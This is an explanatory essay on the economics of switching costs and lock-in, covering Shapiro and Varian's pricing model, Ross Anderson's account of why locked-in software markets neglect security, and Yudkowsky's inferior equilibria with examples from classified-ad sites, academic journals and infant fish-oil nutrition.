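# Switching costs and lock-in, from Information Rules to inadequate equilibria

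## Shapiro and Varian's model of switching costs (1998)

A switching cost is everything a customer and the new supplier must spend or give up for the customer to change supplier. It may include money, such as a cancellation fee, as well as time, lost files or skills that are useless with the new product. When the switching cost exceeds the benefit of a better alternative, the customer stays, which economists call lock-in. According to Farrell and Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006), the theory has roots in the 1960s and grew rapidly in the 1980s. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian explained it to managers in *Information Rules* (1998). From 2001, the security engineer Ross Anderson used the same economics to ask why successful software was so insecure and how firms could use security features to keep customers. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on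 AI and rationality, described a related trap in which groups stay in a bad arrangement because nobody gains by leaving on their own.

Shapiro and Varian were both professors at the University of California, Berkeley, and Shapiro had recently served as deputy assistant attorney general for economics in the US Justice Department's antitrust division. They wrote for people running businesses in the early years of the web, who they thought focused too much on technology and too little on economics. They argued, "Technology changes. Economic laws do not," and drew many of their parallels from the telephone companies of a century earlier.

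Shapiro and Varian illustrate switching costs with a record collection. When Sony and Philips introduced the compact disc, a household with a turntable and a shelf of LPs faced a switching cost, because LPs do not play in a CD player and the family would have to buy its music again. Households that did not think better sound was worth that expense were locked in to vinyl. The people who already owned a firm's turntables were its installed base, or existing customers. Record companies were complementors, firms whose products make a platform more useful. Turntables also had a network effect, meaning that they became more valuable to each user as more people used them, because record companies pressed more records when more homes had turntables. Despite these advantages for the LP, CDs were enough of an improvement that buyers replaced their collections. Shapiro and Varian note that quadraphonic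 sound and digital audiotape did much worse.

### The price model

*Switching Costs* (Shapiro and Varian, 1998), a set of notes written to accompany the book, models sellers who can charge locked-in customers more but must first compete to attract them. The example is internet service. Many identical providers each spend c a month to serve a customer, so with no switching costs the monthly price p would equal c. In the model, however, changing provider costs the customer s, the money value of the nuisance. To attract customers, providers offer a discount d on the first month, after which they all charge the same p. The monthly interest rate is r.

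A customer who switches pays p − d now, pays p in every later month (a stream worth p/r today) and bears the nuisance s. A customer who stays pays p now and p in every later month. Switching is therefore worthwhile when

(p − d) + p/r + s < p + p/r

The printed notes reverse the inequality sign by mistake. The later payments cancel, so the condition reduces to s < d. A provider needs a discount of at least s to attract anyone and has no reason to offer more, so competition leads to d = s.

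The provider gives up the discount at once and earns p − c every month. Competition drives the lifetime profit on a customer to zero:

(p − c) − s + (p − c)/r = 0

and rearranging gives the price:

p = c + s·r/(1 + r)

In effect, the provider lends the customer s on the first day and collects interest forever. The fraction is r/(1 + r) rather than r because the customer pays the first instalment immediately.

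If c = $20, s = $100 and r = 1% a month, the markup is $100 × 0.01/1.01, or about 99 cents, and the price is $20.99. With the $100 discount, the customer's first month costs $20.99 − $100 = −$79.01, so the provider pays the customer to join. In return, the provider collects the markup in the first month and every month after, which at 1% a month has a present value of $100.

Suppose the provider also earns $5 a month by showing the customer advertisements. Serving the customer now costs $15 net, and the price falls to $15.99, below the $20 cost of running the service. Shapiro and Varian were thinking of America Online, which earned a substantial part of its operating revenue from advertising and so had good reason to offer large discounts at sign-up.

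### What a customer is worth, and who pays

In the simplest model, a customer's value to the provider equals the customer's cost of leaving, which here is $100. Outside that model, the new provider's expenses also count. The course slides *Recognizing Lock-In*, which follow the book's fifth chapter, describe a customer who would lose $50 by switching and a new provider that would spend $25 setting up the account, for a total switching cost of $75. The new provider can cover both costs and still gain if it expects to make $100 from the customer, but it should not pursue the customer if it expects only $70.

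Singh (2000), in *Achieving Customer Lock-In*, a textbook chapter based on the book, adds that an incumbent with a better or cheaper product earns that advantage on top of the switching cost. Summing over customers gives the value of an installed base, except where network effects mean that the cost of moving a whole group (the collective switching cost) has to be considered separately. Buyers of credit-card businesses value them in much the same way. According to the slides, $100 million of card balances sells for about $120 million, and the extra pays for customers who are unlikely to move. The switching cost per customer can be quite small. Losing an email address is a minor nuisance, but that cost may be large compared with what a provider earns from one household.

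By the same arithmetic, a customer who seems overcharged in month thirty was already compensated by the discount in month one. A payment of $20.99 a month for ever is worth $2,120 today. Subtracting the $100 discount leaves $2,020, which is today's value of the cost of serving a customer at $20 a month for ever. Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, gives the example of a $150 printer whose replacement cartridges cost $50 each. The printer is cheap because the cartridges are expensive, so people who print very little benefit.

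Lock-in therefore leaves buyers worse off only if something else also goes wrong. Competition at sign-up may be weak, so that the provider can charge the later markups without first giving the $100 discount. Or the switching cost may rise after the customer joins. Suppose it rises from $100 to $300 as files pile up, and neither side had allowed for the increase when agreeing on the discount. The provider can now charge $22.97 a month, collecting markups worth $300 against a discount of $100, which leaves the customer $200 worse off.

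Farrell and Klemperer point out that identical, far-sighted sellers bid away the future profit whether or not the buyer foresees the later prices. But when sellers' later costs differ, a short-sighted buyer, who looks only at the opening offer, can end up paying more in total.

### Types of lock-in and the lock-in cycle

Much depends on the size of s and whether it grows, so Shapiro and Varian sorted lock-in by the source of the cost. The table lists their seven types, with the trends that the course slides and Singh give for them.

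| Source of lock-in | What leaving costs | How the cost changes |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Damages for breaking the agreement | Falls as the end date nears |
| Durable equipment | Replacing machines that still work | Falls as they age |
| Brand-specific training | Learning a new system, and working slowly meanwhile | Rises with use |
| Information and data formats | Converting files, with some risk of losing them | Rises as files accumulate |
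| Specialised suppliers | Finding another supplier, and sometimes funding one | May rise if other firms let the skill lapse |
| Search | Time spent comparing alternatives, plus the new seller's marketing | May fall as buyers move online |
| Loyalty schemes | Points and status left behind | Rises as points build up |

A single purchase often combines several of these. The US telephone company Bell Atlantic spent $3 billion on AT&T's 5ESS digital switches, which ran on a proprietary operating system. Getting the switches to recognise the new 888 toll-free numbers then cost $8 million, and voice dialling another $10 million, according to *Recognizing Lock-In* (2006), National Chiao Tung University's lecture notes on the book. The switches lose value every year, but the staff's knowledge of them and the records kept on them do not.

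Shapiro and Varian describe lock-in as a cycle. The customer selects a brand and samples it, often on an introductory offer. The customer then becomes entrenched by buying add-ons, learning the commands and storing data, and is locked in until the next choice of brand, when the cycle starts again. Singh observes that only the selection of a brand is an identifiable event. The other stages blend into one another, and a seller would rather the customer did not notice them.

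Most of the advice to buyers therefore concerns the period before they sign. Varian (1998), in *Managing Lock-In*, a set of slides for a Berkeley course, told buyers to bargain hard at that stage and to convince the seller that they would find it expensive to leave. This follows from d = s, because a seller who expects to keep a customer will pay more to get one. After signing, buyers should keep a second supplier, choose open systems where they can, keep control of their data, and occasionally move part of their business elsewhere.

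Varian also warned against partial contracts. Farrell and Klemperer explain that if a contract fixes the price but not the quality, the seller can exploit the customer by cutting quality, which may be more wasteful than charging a high price.

The slides set out three steps for sellers: invest, entrench and leverage. A seller should first spend on building an installed base, taking into account what each customer will bring in later, and then strengthen lock-in through proprietary features and loyalty schemes. After that, it can sell the same customers complementary products, or sell other firms access to them, as America Online did with its subscribers' attention. A seller should also extend contracts before they run out and stagger their end dates, so that a customer's contracts never all expire at once. Market share is a poor guide to lock-in. Netscape's Navigator browser had a large share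 but little lock-in, while Computer Associates, which sold software for IBM mainframes, had strong lock-in with a small share.

### When switching costs soften competition

In the 1998 model, lock-in does little more than move money from later months to the first one. Farrell and Klemperer's 2007 survey in the *Handbook of Industrial Organization* starts from nearly the same result. In their two-period version, a seller with costs c₁ and c₂ charges c₁ − s in the first period and c₂ + s in the second, where s is the buyer's switching cost. The buyer gets a bargain and then a "ripoff", and pays c₁ + c₂ in total. Most of the survey examines how easily this result fails to hold.

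This result fails if sellers cannot give buyers the whole future profit upfront. A first month at minus $79.01 would attract people who take the cash and leave, so real sellers offer less, or spend the money on advertising that doesn't benefit the buyer. The result can also fail if there are only two sellers and customers differ in how hard they find it to leave. A customer who leaves one seller can then go only to the other, which can keep a profit even on new customers. With three or more firms selling the same thing, at least two compete for every customer who switches, and the profit goes back to the buyer.

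Competition weakens further when a firm must charge old and new customers the same price. A firm with many locked-in customers would rather keep its price high and earn from them than cut it to win new ones. Farrell and Klemperer call such a firm a "fat cat", and a smaller rival can safely price just below it. Buyers' expectations usually weaken competition too. Buyers who expect a price cut to be temporary give it little weight, because their choice of supplier will outlast it, so sellers have less reason to cut prices. Switching costs lower prices only if buyers expect a price cut to last longer than their own tastes.

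Farrell and Klemperer judge, on the basis of theory, that switching costs on balance raise both prices and profits. They knew of no convincing evidence from real markets about the effect on profits, only a laboratory experiment that supported the theory.

The fat cat's high price helps a small entrant, which can win people new to the market even if its own costs are somewhat higher. This requires a steady flow of newcomers, no large economies of scale and an incumbent that charges everyone the same price. An entrant that needs volume has a much harder time, because it must win customers who already have a supplier. Suppose the last customer it needs has a switching cost of $100. If the entrant can also set only one price, it must undercut the incumbent by $100 for everyone, including customers whose switching cost is $30 and newcomers who have none. Switching costs can therefore keep out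 a large entrant that would have served customers at a lower total cost, even with the cost of switching included. In 2001 the UK Competition Commission blocked a merger between the banks Lloyds TSB and Abbey National, although Abbey National had only 5% of personal banking. Part of the reasoning was that new banks would find entry very hard, and that in such markets small firms tend to compete harder than large ones.

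Sellers can also bid for each other's customers by paying their switching costs. Chen and Sacks (2022) modelled this in markets with network effects and found that consumers gain from the payments. But the firm with the larger installed base always pays more of the cost than its rival, so an early leader can come to dominate the market.

Farrell and Klemperer prefer to reduce the switching cost itself through compatibility, meaning products that work with a rival's. Incompatibility is wasteful even where lifetime prices are competitive, because some customers bear the cost of switching and others may stay with a supplier that no longer suits them. It also protects firms' profits and discourages large entrants, so firms probably choose it too often. Once US businesses could take their toll-free numbers to a new carrier, the largest carrier cut its prices substantially. The wireless industry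 fought hard against the same rule for mobile numbers.

Incompatibility can sometimes lower the price buyers pay. Suppose two firms each make both halves of a system. One half costs the first firm $10 to make and the second firm $15, and the costs are reversed for the other half. If the halves are compatible, the firm with the lower cost for each half can charge just under its rival's $15 cost, and the buyer pays about $30 for the system. If they are incompatible, the firms compete to sell complete systems that cost each of them $25 to make, and the buyer pays $25. This result depends on there being only two firms, and it may well reverse with more makers of each half.

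Farrell and Klemperer therefore recommend a cautious policy. Regulators should look closely when a firm with market power builds in a switching cost even though a compatible product would have cost no more. But they should not treat an incumbent's resistance to compatibility as proof of overcharging, because any incumbent with locked-in customers will resist it, including one that initially paid as much to win those customers as they were worth.

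## Ross Anderson on why locked-in markets neglect security (2001 onwards)

A seller can exploit locked-in customers through poor quality as well as high prices, and security is an especially hard quality for buyers to judge. Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge came to the problem through bank fraud. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalls wondering why US banks spent less on security than British ones even though they bore more of the liability for card fraud. In May 2000 he discussed this with Hal Varian, who suggested that British banks had grown careless because the law shielded them from the cost. Varian also gave him a copy of *Information Rules*. Anderson was then finishing his textbook *Security Engineering*, and he increasingly found that incentives connected its case histories. He turned the new economic material into a paper, which he presented to about 17 people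 at a conference in December 2001. The following June, he and Varian held the first workshop on the economics of security at Berkeley.

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as poor technology does. When a US customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks neglected their systems until fraud became an epidemic. Anderson also used Varian's example of a computer owner who might pay $100 for software to protect the machine but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon.

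In both examples, the party who could prevent the harm does not bear it. Neither involves lock-in, but Anderson introduces switching costs when he discusses software platforms such as Windows.

### From market race to late security

Anderson took three features of these markets from Shapiro and Varian. The first is the network effect. Once developers expected the PC to outsell Apple's Mac, they wrote for the PC first, and the growing choice of programs brought in more buyers. The second is that the first copy of a program may cost millions and later copies almost nothing, so rivals selling the same thing would drive its price towards zero. The third is the switching cost, which determines how much each customer is worth to the seller. All three favour a single dominant firm, and together they make winning early extremely valuable.

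Suppose ten million customers will each end up with a switching cost of $100, so that the winner's installed base is worth $1 billion. If six months of extra security work would cut a firm's chance of winning from 50% to 40%, the delay costs it $100 million on average, in addition to the cost of the work itself. Anderson therefore called the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets, though cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

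Buyers do little to correct this, because they can't tell secure software from insecure and so won't pay extra for security. Anderson borrowed the point from George Akerlof's work on used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they offer an average price, the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and mostly bad cars remain. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, add that in some cases even the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is.

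A platform competing for a market also has to attract complementors, here the firms that write applications, and strict access controls make their work harder. Windows 95 and 98 came with little or no security. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which made the controls irrelevant. Anderson's explanation was that compulsory security would have made the platform less valuable to developers, and so less likely to win the market.

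For the same reason, platforms left much of the security work to users. In the mid-1990s, Microsoft and Netscape were fighting over the browser market, and both adopted SSL, the encryption that protects web payments. SSL left users to decide whether a website's certificate was genuine, which allowed phishing. A competing protocol, SET, would have required banks to issue a certificate to every customer who wanted to shop online. *Economics*, a chapter in the 2020 edition of Anderson's *Security Engineering*, attributes SET's failure to the cost to banks.

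Once a platform has won, it no longer needs to be so accommodating. It can add security, and it has reason to design that security to lock customers in or please complementors in new markets as well. In the textbook, Anderson sums up the customer's experience as "poor security, then security for someone else". He finds the same sequence in mainframes, PCs, routers, phones and social networks in his 2014 slides, *Privacy versus government surveillance*.

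In this account, firms neglect security for two reasons. Before a firm wins the market, competition pushes it to ship early. Afterwards, customers who cannot easily leave put less pressure on it to improve. More competition should therefore worsen the first problem and ease the second.

### Security features that raise switching costs

Selling printers cheaply to profit from the cartridges fails if another firm can sell cartridges that fit. Anderson reported in 2001, on the word of a company that sold authentication chips, that some makers had begun to put cryptographic checks in their laser printers. A printer that detected a rival's toner cartridge quietly dropped from 1,200 dots per inch to 300. Phone makers could use the same method to detect a competitor's battery and drain it faster. An owner who wants cheaper toner must either accept worse printing or replace the printer, and the cryptography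 does nothing to protect them.

Microsoft Passport gave users a single login for many websites. A participating site redirected its visitors to Microsoft's server, which checked their identity and returned the result in encrypted cookies. By 2001 Passport had 40 million users and handled an average of 400 logins a second. Anderson thought it had two other purposes, sharing data on shoppers and tying sites to Microsoft's software. Participating sites could exchange shoppers' data, so each new site made membership more valuable to the rest, and Microsoft could collect data from all of them. Because Passport used Microsoft's own variant of Kerberos, a standard login protocol, sites had to run Microsoft's web server instead of Apache's or Netscape's. Microsoft reportedly removed that restriction in a later release, but sites still could not run their own login server.

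Passport had obvious security weaknesses. It held every user's credit-card details in one place, and anyone who stole a user's cookie file could impersonate that user. Still, a login service has to hold some sensitive data centrally. Anderson inferred that Passport was mainly a bid for market control from its design rather than from evidence of Microsoft's intentions.

Anderson's textbook estimates the cost of this kind of lock-in for an office of 100 people, each using a $150 copy of Microsoft Office. The firm could save $15,000 by moving to LibreOffice, which is free. If installing it, retraining staff and converting files cost less than $15,000, the firm would move. If they cost more, Microsoft would raise its price. The $15,000 is therefore an estimate of the firm's switching cost, if the two products are otherwise equally good. The previous edition used a price of $500 a copy. Google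 Docs and similar services then made it cheaper to leave, and by 2019 Anderson could find copies for $59.99.

A security feature can raise the switching cost. In 2003 Microsoft introduced rights management for documents, which let the sender of a Word file stop the recipient from printing it or reading it after a set date. Control over a file passed from the computer's owner to the file's author. An office that wanted to switch to other software might have to ask thousands of customers for permission to convert the documents they had sent. If that added $10,000 to the switching cost, Microsoft could charge $250 a copy instead of $150.

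Rights management failed at the time. American companies recognised it as lock-in, European governments objected that the wider scheme behind it excluded small firms, and Microsoft could not get the technology to work properly in Windows Vista. Customers who foresee a switching cost can refuse it, at least when they are large and the old product still works. But by 2020, both Microsoft and Google offered similar restricted email through their cloud services.

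### Competition and the speed of patches

Most tests of Anderson's argument measure how quickly vendors release patches, the updates that fix security flaws. In *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005) separated two ways in which other vendors might speed up a patch's release. First, users can compare a slow vendor with a rival that sells a similar product. Second, when several vendors' products share a flaw, the first patch reveals it to attackers, which puts pressure on the other vendors even if their products are quite different.

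Competition for users brought patches forward by 52 days on average, and the threat of disclosure by about 24 days. Vendors with 10% higher sales of a product patched it about two and a half days sooner. This last result is slight evidence against the idea that large vendors neglect their customers, although a large vendor also gains more from each patch, because a patch costs about the same to write however many people use it. A later version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), again compared flaws shared by different numbers of rivals and non-rivals.

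Patching speed reflects how a vendor treats existing customers, but it is a poor guide to how many flaws the product had at launch. Competition may have the opposite effect on those. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a vendor choosing when to release a program. A monopolist releases it later than would be best for society, with fewer bugs. With two vendors, the one whose product customers value more releases earlier than the monopolist would, with more bugs, and then spends more on patches. This is close to Anderson's "version 3" strategy, but in the model customers gain because they get the product sooner and better support afterwards.

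Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, found that more competitors could slow patching too. Jo studied web browsers, which are free to users and earn money from search advertising, so vendors compete on quality and not on price. In Jo's model, n browser vendors each choose a level of security q. A share B of users is loyal and never moves, partly because of switching costs, and the remaining users divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to security. Each user brings in revenue a, and security costs kq²/2, where k sets how expensive it is. Each vendor then chooses

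q = √((1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/k)

A monopolist spends nothing on security, since doing so would bring it no new users. Security is highest with two vendors and falls as more enter, because each has a smaller share of users to gain. With eight vendors it is about two-thirds of the two-vendor level. User loyalty lowers security however many vendors compete. If three-quarters of users never move, security is half what it would be if everyone were free to switch. In this model, then, lock-in weakens security, but adding competitors helps only if there was a single vendor to begin with.

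Jo tested the model on 586 browser flaws patched between 2007 and 2016, which vendors took an average of 100 days to fix. Patches arrived about five days sooner with one fewer competitor. This benefit was smaller for a browser with more than 40% or 50% of the market, though the difference was statistically significant under only one of the two methods used. Jo reached the same conclusions in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (2024), using data from 2009 to 2018.

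The earlier data are limited because they cover only periods with four to eight browser vendors, never a monopoly, and because three-quarters of the flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The results can still be reconciled with those of Arora and colleagues, who compared vendors of many kinds of software by how many of them shared a particular flaw. A vendor may patch faster when a rival has the same flaw, yet invest less when the market contains many rivals.

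Jo also found that patches came about 50 days sooner when researchers' programmes published a flaw within their usual deadline. This probably overstates the effect of deadlines, because the programmes could also publish a flaw once it was patched, so a quick patch would itself lead to early publication.

### One dominant system

In 2003 Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on the danger of a software monoculture, in which most computers run the same system. As Jo summarises it, they argued that one flaw exposes everyone to the same attack, and that a dominant vendor has less reason to provide good security.

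The WannaCry and Petya attacks of 2017 support the first claim better than the second. They hit hospitals, ports and telephone companies, but only computers running Windows, which then had 87% of the desktop market. Microsoft had released a patch in March, two months before WannaCry and three before Petya, so the immediate problem was that many users had not installed it. Jo also doubts that anyone could show that Google, which by then dominated browsers and phone operating systems, provided worse security than it would have with stronger rivals.

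Buyers' choices can create shared risk even when the vendor is careful. Malware writers targeted Windows through the 2000s and 2010s because it ran on more machines, so people who paid more for a Mac got a safer computer that ran fewer programs. Part of that safety came from the Mac's small market share and would have shrunk if everyone had bought one. A buyer who chooses Windows for its software adds a little to everyone else's risk without compensating them, like the owner of the unprotected computer in Varian's example.

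Microsoft's later decision to prioritize security doesn't fit easily with Anderson's argument. In January 2002 Bill Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features, and Microsoft halted development until all its engineers had taken a course in secure coding. It then invested in better testing, tools that search code for errors, and regular patches. According to *Economics*, the number and lifetime of exploitable flaws kept falling in later releases of Windows.

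The timing fits Anderson's sequence, since Windows already dominated its market. So does the security researcher Peter Gutmann's finding that Microsoft later put much more effort into protecting premium video than into protecting users' credit-card numbers. But secure coding and free patches do not lock anyone in, and Anderson says Microsoft acted because security problems had annoyed its customers, so even locked-in customers evidently had some influence. The episode supports the prediction that security comes late, but only weakly, because almost any improvement after 2002 would have matched the predicted timing. It also counts against any stronger claim that a dominant firm will add security only to protect its position.

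### Moving the cost back to vendors

Making vendors liable for the damage is the obvious remedy if software is insecure because vendors don't bear the cost, but Anderson and Moore saw insurance as a practical obstacle. An insurer can cover house fires because they rarely all happen at once, whereas a single flaw in Windows could produce claims from customers worldwide. They thought Microsoft would probably be unable to buy cover if the law made it liable.

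Under the Common Criteria, an official international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor usually chooses and pays the laboratory, so it has reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. Private approval schemes for websites did no better. Ben Edelman found that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those that one large certifier had approved.

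European law has instead placed specific duties on manufacturers. Since January 2022, a 2019 directive on the sale of goods has required firms to maintain the software in products with digital components for at least two years, and for longer where customers can reasonably expect it. Anderson thought this would probably mean ten years for cars and household appliances.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, goes much further. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Manufacturers must design products securely, ship them with secure default settings and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties address several of Anderson's complaints, since a firm that rushes a product to market must pay for the later fixes and may not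 leave basic protection to the user.

Most of the Act's requirements do not apply yet. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the duty to report began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The duty covers products already on the market. The requirements on design, default settings and updates follow on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers of most products may assess their own compliance. Outside assessment is mainly for products that the Act classes as important or critical, and the manufacturer will choose and pay the assessor, as under the Common Criteria.

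## Yudkowsky on why worse arrangements persist (2017)

Anderson's office of 100 people stays with Microsoft because leaving would cost it money. Many people stay with a product even when leaving is free, because everyone they deal with uses it too. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this problem using the game theory concept of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing their own choice while everyone else keeps theirs. A group may have several Nash equilibria, some better for everyone than others. Yudkowsky knew of no standard term for being stuck in a worse one, so he called it an inferior equilibrium.

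The chapter "Moloch's Toolbox" gives three causes of institutional failure. Decision-makers may gain nothing by deciding well, they may lack information that someone else has but cannot convincingly pass on, or the group may be in an inferior equilibrium. Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. The poet Allen Ginsberg used the name for the evils of modern society, and the blogger Scott Alexander later used it for coordination failures that everyone hates and nobody controls.

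Most of the chapter is a conversation. A visitor from a better-run world asks why things on Earth work so badly, a student called Simplicio blames stupid and wicked people, and an economist called Cecie explains how sensible people could produce the same results.

### Moving 100 users to a better site

When Yudkowsky was writing, the classified-ads site Craigslist had no way for buyers and sellers to rate each other. He imagines Danslist, a site everyone would prefer if everyone used it. Buyers and sellers each stay on Craigslist because the other group is there, so the first person to try Danslist finds "an empty parking lot". Yudkowsky calls this a two-factor market.

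Suppose 100 people use the old site, and each gets a value of 1 from every other person on it. On the new site, every other person is worth 1.5. Each user now gets 99, and would get 148.5 if everyone moved. If m other people move, a user who joins them gets 1.5m and a user who stays gets 99 − m. Moving therefore pays when

1.5m > 99 − m

which means that at least 40 others must move. If each user also has a private switching cost of 20, the condition becomes

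1.5m − 20 > 99 − m

and the number rises to 48.

If all the users moved together, each would still be 29.5 better off. But a user who moves alone gives up 99 and spends 20. Even if the new site refunds the 20, that user loses 99, so moving alone still isn't worthwhile. The refund only reduces the number of others who must also move to make switching worthwhile, from 48 to 40.

The new site could instead pay people to join one at a time. If users consider only who has already moved, the first person must be paid 119, the second 116.5 and the 48th 1.5, after which the rest will join without payment. The payments total 2,892, about three times the same 48 people's private switching costs. Users who expect the site to fill up will accept less, so sellers try hard to look like winners. Varian recalls that when two standards for fast modems were competing, each side advertised a market share of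 80%.

Shapiro and Varian had already named this problem the collective switching cost. In his course slides *Networks and Positive Feedback*, Varian (1998) called it "even worse than individual lock-in" because of the cost of coordination. He later compared it to changing the side of the road on which a country drives. In his model of network goods, adoption falls back to nothing below a critical mass of users, and above it, each new user attracts more. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, add that switching costs give a seller power over existing customers, whereas network effects also give it power over other buyers.

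Varian's slides suggest two ways for a newcomer to break in. One is to be so much better that people will put up with the change, and the slides cite ten times better as a rule of thumb. Even then, a user in the example would need ten others to move. The other way is to be compatible with the existing service. If Danslist could display Craigslist's advertisements and pass on replies, someone who moved alone would lose very little.

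A newcomer can also start with a small group. Craigslist began in San Francisco, so it needed only enough buyers and sellers in one city. A later rival would find those people already using Craigslist. Facebook avoided much of this difficulty when it launched Marketplace in 2016, because the buyers and sellers already had Facebook accounts. This is consistent with *Networks and Positive Feedback*, the chapter of *Information Rules* in which Shapiro and Varian describe information markets as a series of temporary monopolies.

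### When a promise is enough

If all 100 users reach the new site, none of them will want to go back, so they need help only with the move itself. A conditional commitment, which is a promise to move that binds only if enough others promise the same, can provide that help. If the pledge takes effect once 81 people have signed, each signer moves with 80 others and gets 100 after subtracting the switching cost, compared with 99 before, even if nobody else follows. A threshold of 49 would be enough to make the remaining users want to follow, but the signers would be worse off than before until they did. If too few people sign, nobody moves and nobody loses anything.

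The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. Yudkowsky's visitor is surprised that people on Earth have this idea and use it mainly to make video games. But the visitor admits that coordination is hard even in a better world. People must trust whoever organises the move and know that others do too. They also have to agree on where to go, which is easy with one Danslist and much harder with five.

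A promise is not enough to solve a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two companies can spend 3 on securing its computers, which saves the other company 5 and itself nothing. If both spend the money, each gains 2. But each company saves 3 by not spending it, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for neither to spend anything. If they promise each other to spend it, each still gains by breaking the promise. They need a contract with a penalty of more than 3, a law, or a long relationship that cheating would ruin. Varian's computer owner, who would not pay even $1 to protect Amazon, has the same incentive to do nothing.

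### Prestige and scientific journals

Some two-factor markets depend on reputation. Yudkowsky describes a magical tower, plainly standing for university, that only fairly intelligent and conscientious people can enter and that takes four years off their lives. Employers begin to prefer people who have been inside, so everyone wants to go, and somebody fences off the tower and charges hundreds of thousands of dollars for entry. A cheaper tower has trouble competing because the most able people go where employers look for them, which keeps employers looking there. Yudkowsky calls this a signalling equilibrium.

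An alternative's first users can also damage its reputation. In Yudkowsky's account, young children and the elderly, who had the most trouble with shoelaces, were the first to wear Velcro shoes. Velcro then became unfashionable for everyone else, whatever its merits.

Beliefs about other people's beliefs can have a similar effect. Suppose investors think that red-haired founders build the best companies. An investor who knows this is nonsense may still refuse to back a blonde founder, because the company will soon need money from other investors. Those investors may not believe it either, but may expect later investors to believe it. The preference for red hair could survive even if nobody believed in it. Yudkowsky thinks that a similar problem keeps American voters with two parties, since a vote for a third candidate is wasted unless many others vote the same way.

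In academic publishing, researchers send their best papers to prestigious journals because university hiring committees look for those titles, and the committees look for those titles because the best papers appear in them. A committee that gave equal weight to lesser journals would, on average, hire weaker candidates, and a young researcher who avoided the famous journals might not get a job. Publishers such as Elsevier can therefore keep raising the price of access, even though academics review the papers without pay. Economists call this income rent, as they do the fee for entering the tower.

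The editors of some journals have managed to leave together. In 2015 the editors and editorial board of *Lingua*, an Elsevier linguistics journal, resigned in a dispute over open access, which makes papers free for anyone to read. They founded *Glossa*, an open-access journal that is now well established. Elsevier kept the name *Lingua* and continued the journal under new editors. In 2023 more than 40 editors left Elsevier's *NeuroImage* over its $3,450 publication fee and started *Imaging Neuroscience* with MIT Press. *NeuroImage* has also continued under new editors.

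An editorial board may have only a few dozen members, many of whom know each other, so it can coordinate a move that thousands of authors could not. But the publisher usually owns the title, which is what hiring committees recognise. A new journal also has no citation record at first, so publishing in it is risky for anyone without a permanent job. In both cases the old journal survived alongside the new one, and the publisher kept part of what had made the journal valuable after the editors left.

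Research funders can coordinate authors by setting rules, because an author who follows a rule is at less of a disadvantage when others must follow it too. Since July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has required papers from research it funds to be free to read in its online archive as soon as a journal publishes them. The Gates Foundation stopped paying publication fees in 2025 and requires its researchers to post free preprints, which are versions of papers shared before journal publication. These rules make it harder for publishers to charge readers, but publishers can charge authors instead, and the prestige of established journals remains largely intact.

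### Fish oil for infants

Yudkowsky's main example comes from medicine. Some babies cannot absorb enough food through their intestines and need nutrition through a vein. US hospitals used a mixture whose fat came from soybean oil, and many of these babies developed severe liver disease. Omegaven, a fish-oil product already sold in Europe, seemed to help. Yudkowsky quoted a popular health book's account of a clinical trial in which 4 of 42 babies on fish oil (about 10%) died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 18 of 49 on soybean oil (about 37%).

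The figures are correct, but the evidence is weaker than "clinical trial" suggests. *Parenteral fish oil improves outcomes in patients with parenteral nutrition-associated liver injury* (2009) compares 42 babies who were given fish oil after they already had liver trouble to 49 others from the same period who had received only soybean oil. The doctors knew which treatment each baby was getting and did not assign treatments at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

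Even so, among the survivors who had no transplant, the liver problem reversed in 19 of 38 babies on fish oil and only 2 of 36 on soybean oil. Part of the benefit may have come from giving less fat. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Effect of Combination of Pure Fish Oil* notes that patients on pure fish oil received at most one gram per kilogram of body weight a day, a lower dose than with other fats.

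The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Omegaven on 27 July 2018, a few months after Yudkowsky's book came out, and hospitals could buy it from December, according to its manufacturer, Fresenius Kabi (2018). In AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018), FDA staff explained that the studies they had reviewed were not designed or large enough to show that fish oil was better than soybean oil, or even as good. The FDA therefore approved Omegaven as a source of calories and fatty acids for children who already had the liver condition, not to prevent it. A follow-up study was to look for fatty-acid deficiency and dangerous fat build-up in the lungs. In March 2022 the FDA extended its approval of SMOFlipid, a mixture of four oils, to children, including newborns (Fresenius Kabi, 2022).

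Yudkowsky wrote that in 2012 only Boston Children's Hospital could provide the better formula, but Texas Children's (2018) reported that both hospitals had been giving babies the formula, Omegaven, for more than a decade under special permission. That permission was hard to get. The FDA (2018) told doctors to apply to use Omegaven as an experimental drug, and one San Antonio hospital even needed a veterinary licence to import it, according to University Health's *UT Health San Antonio study contributes to FDA approval of fish oil*.

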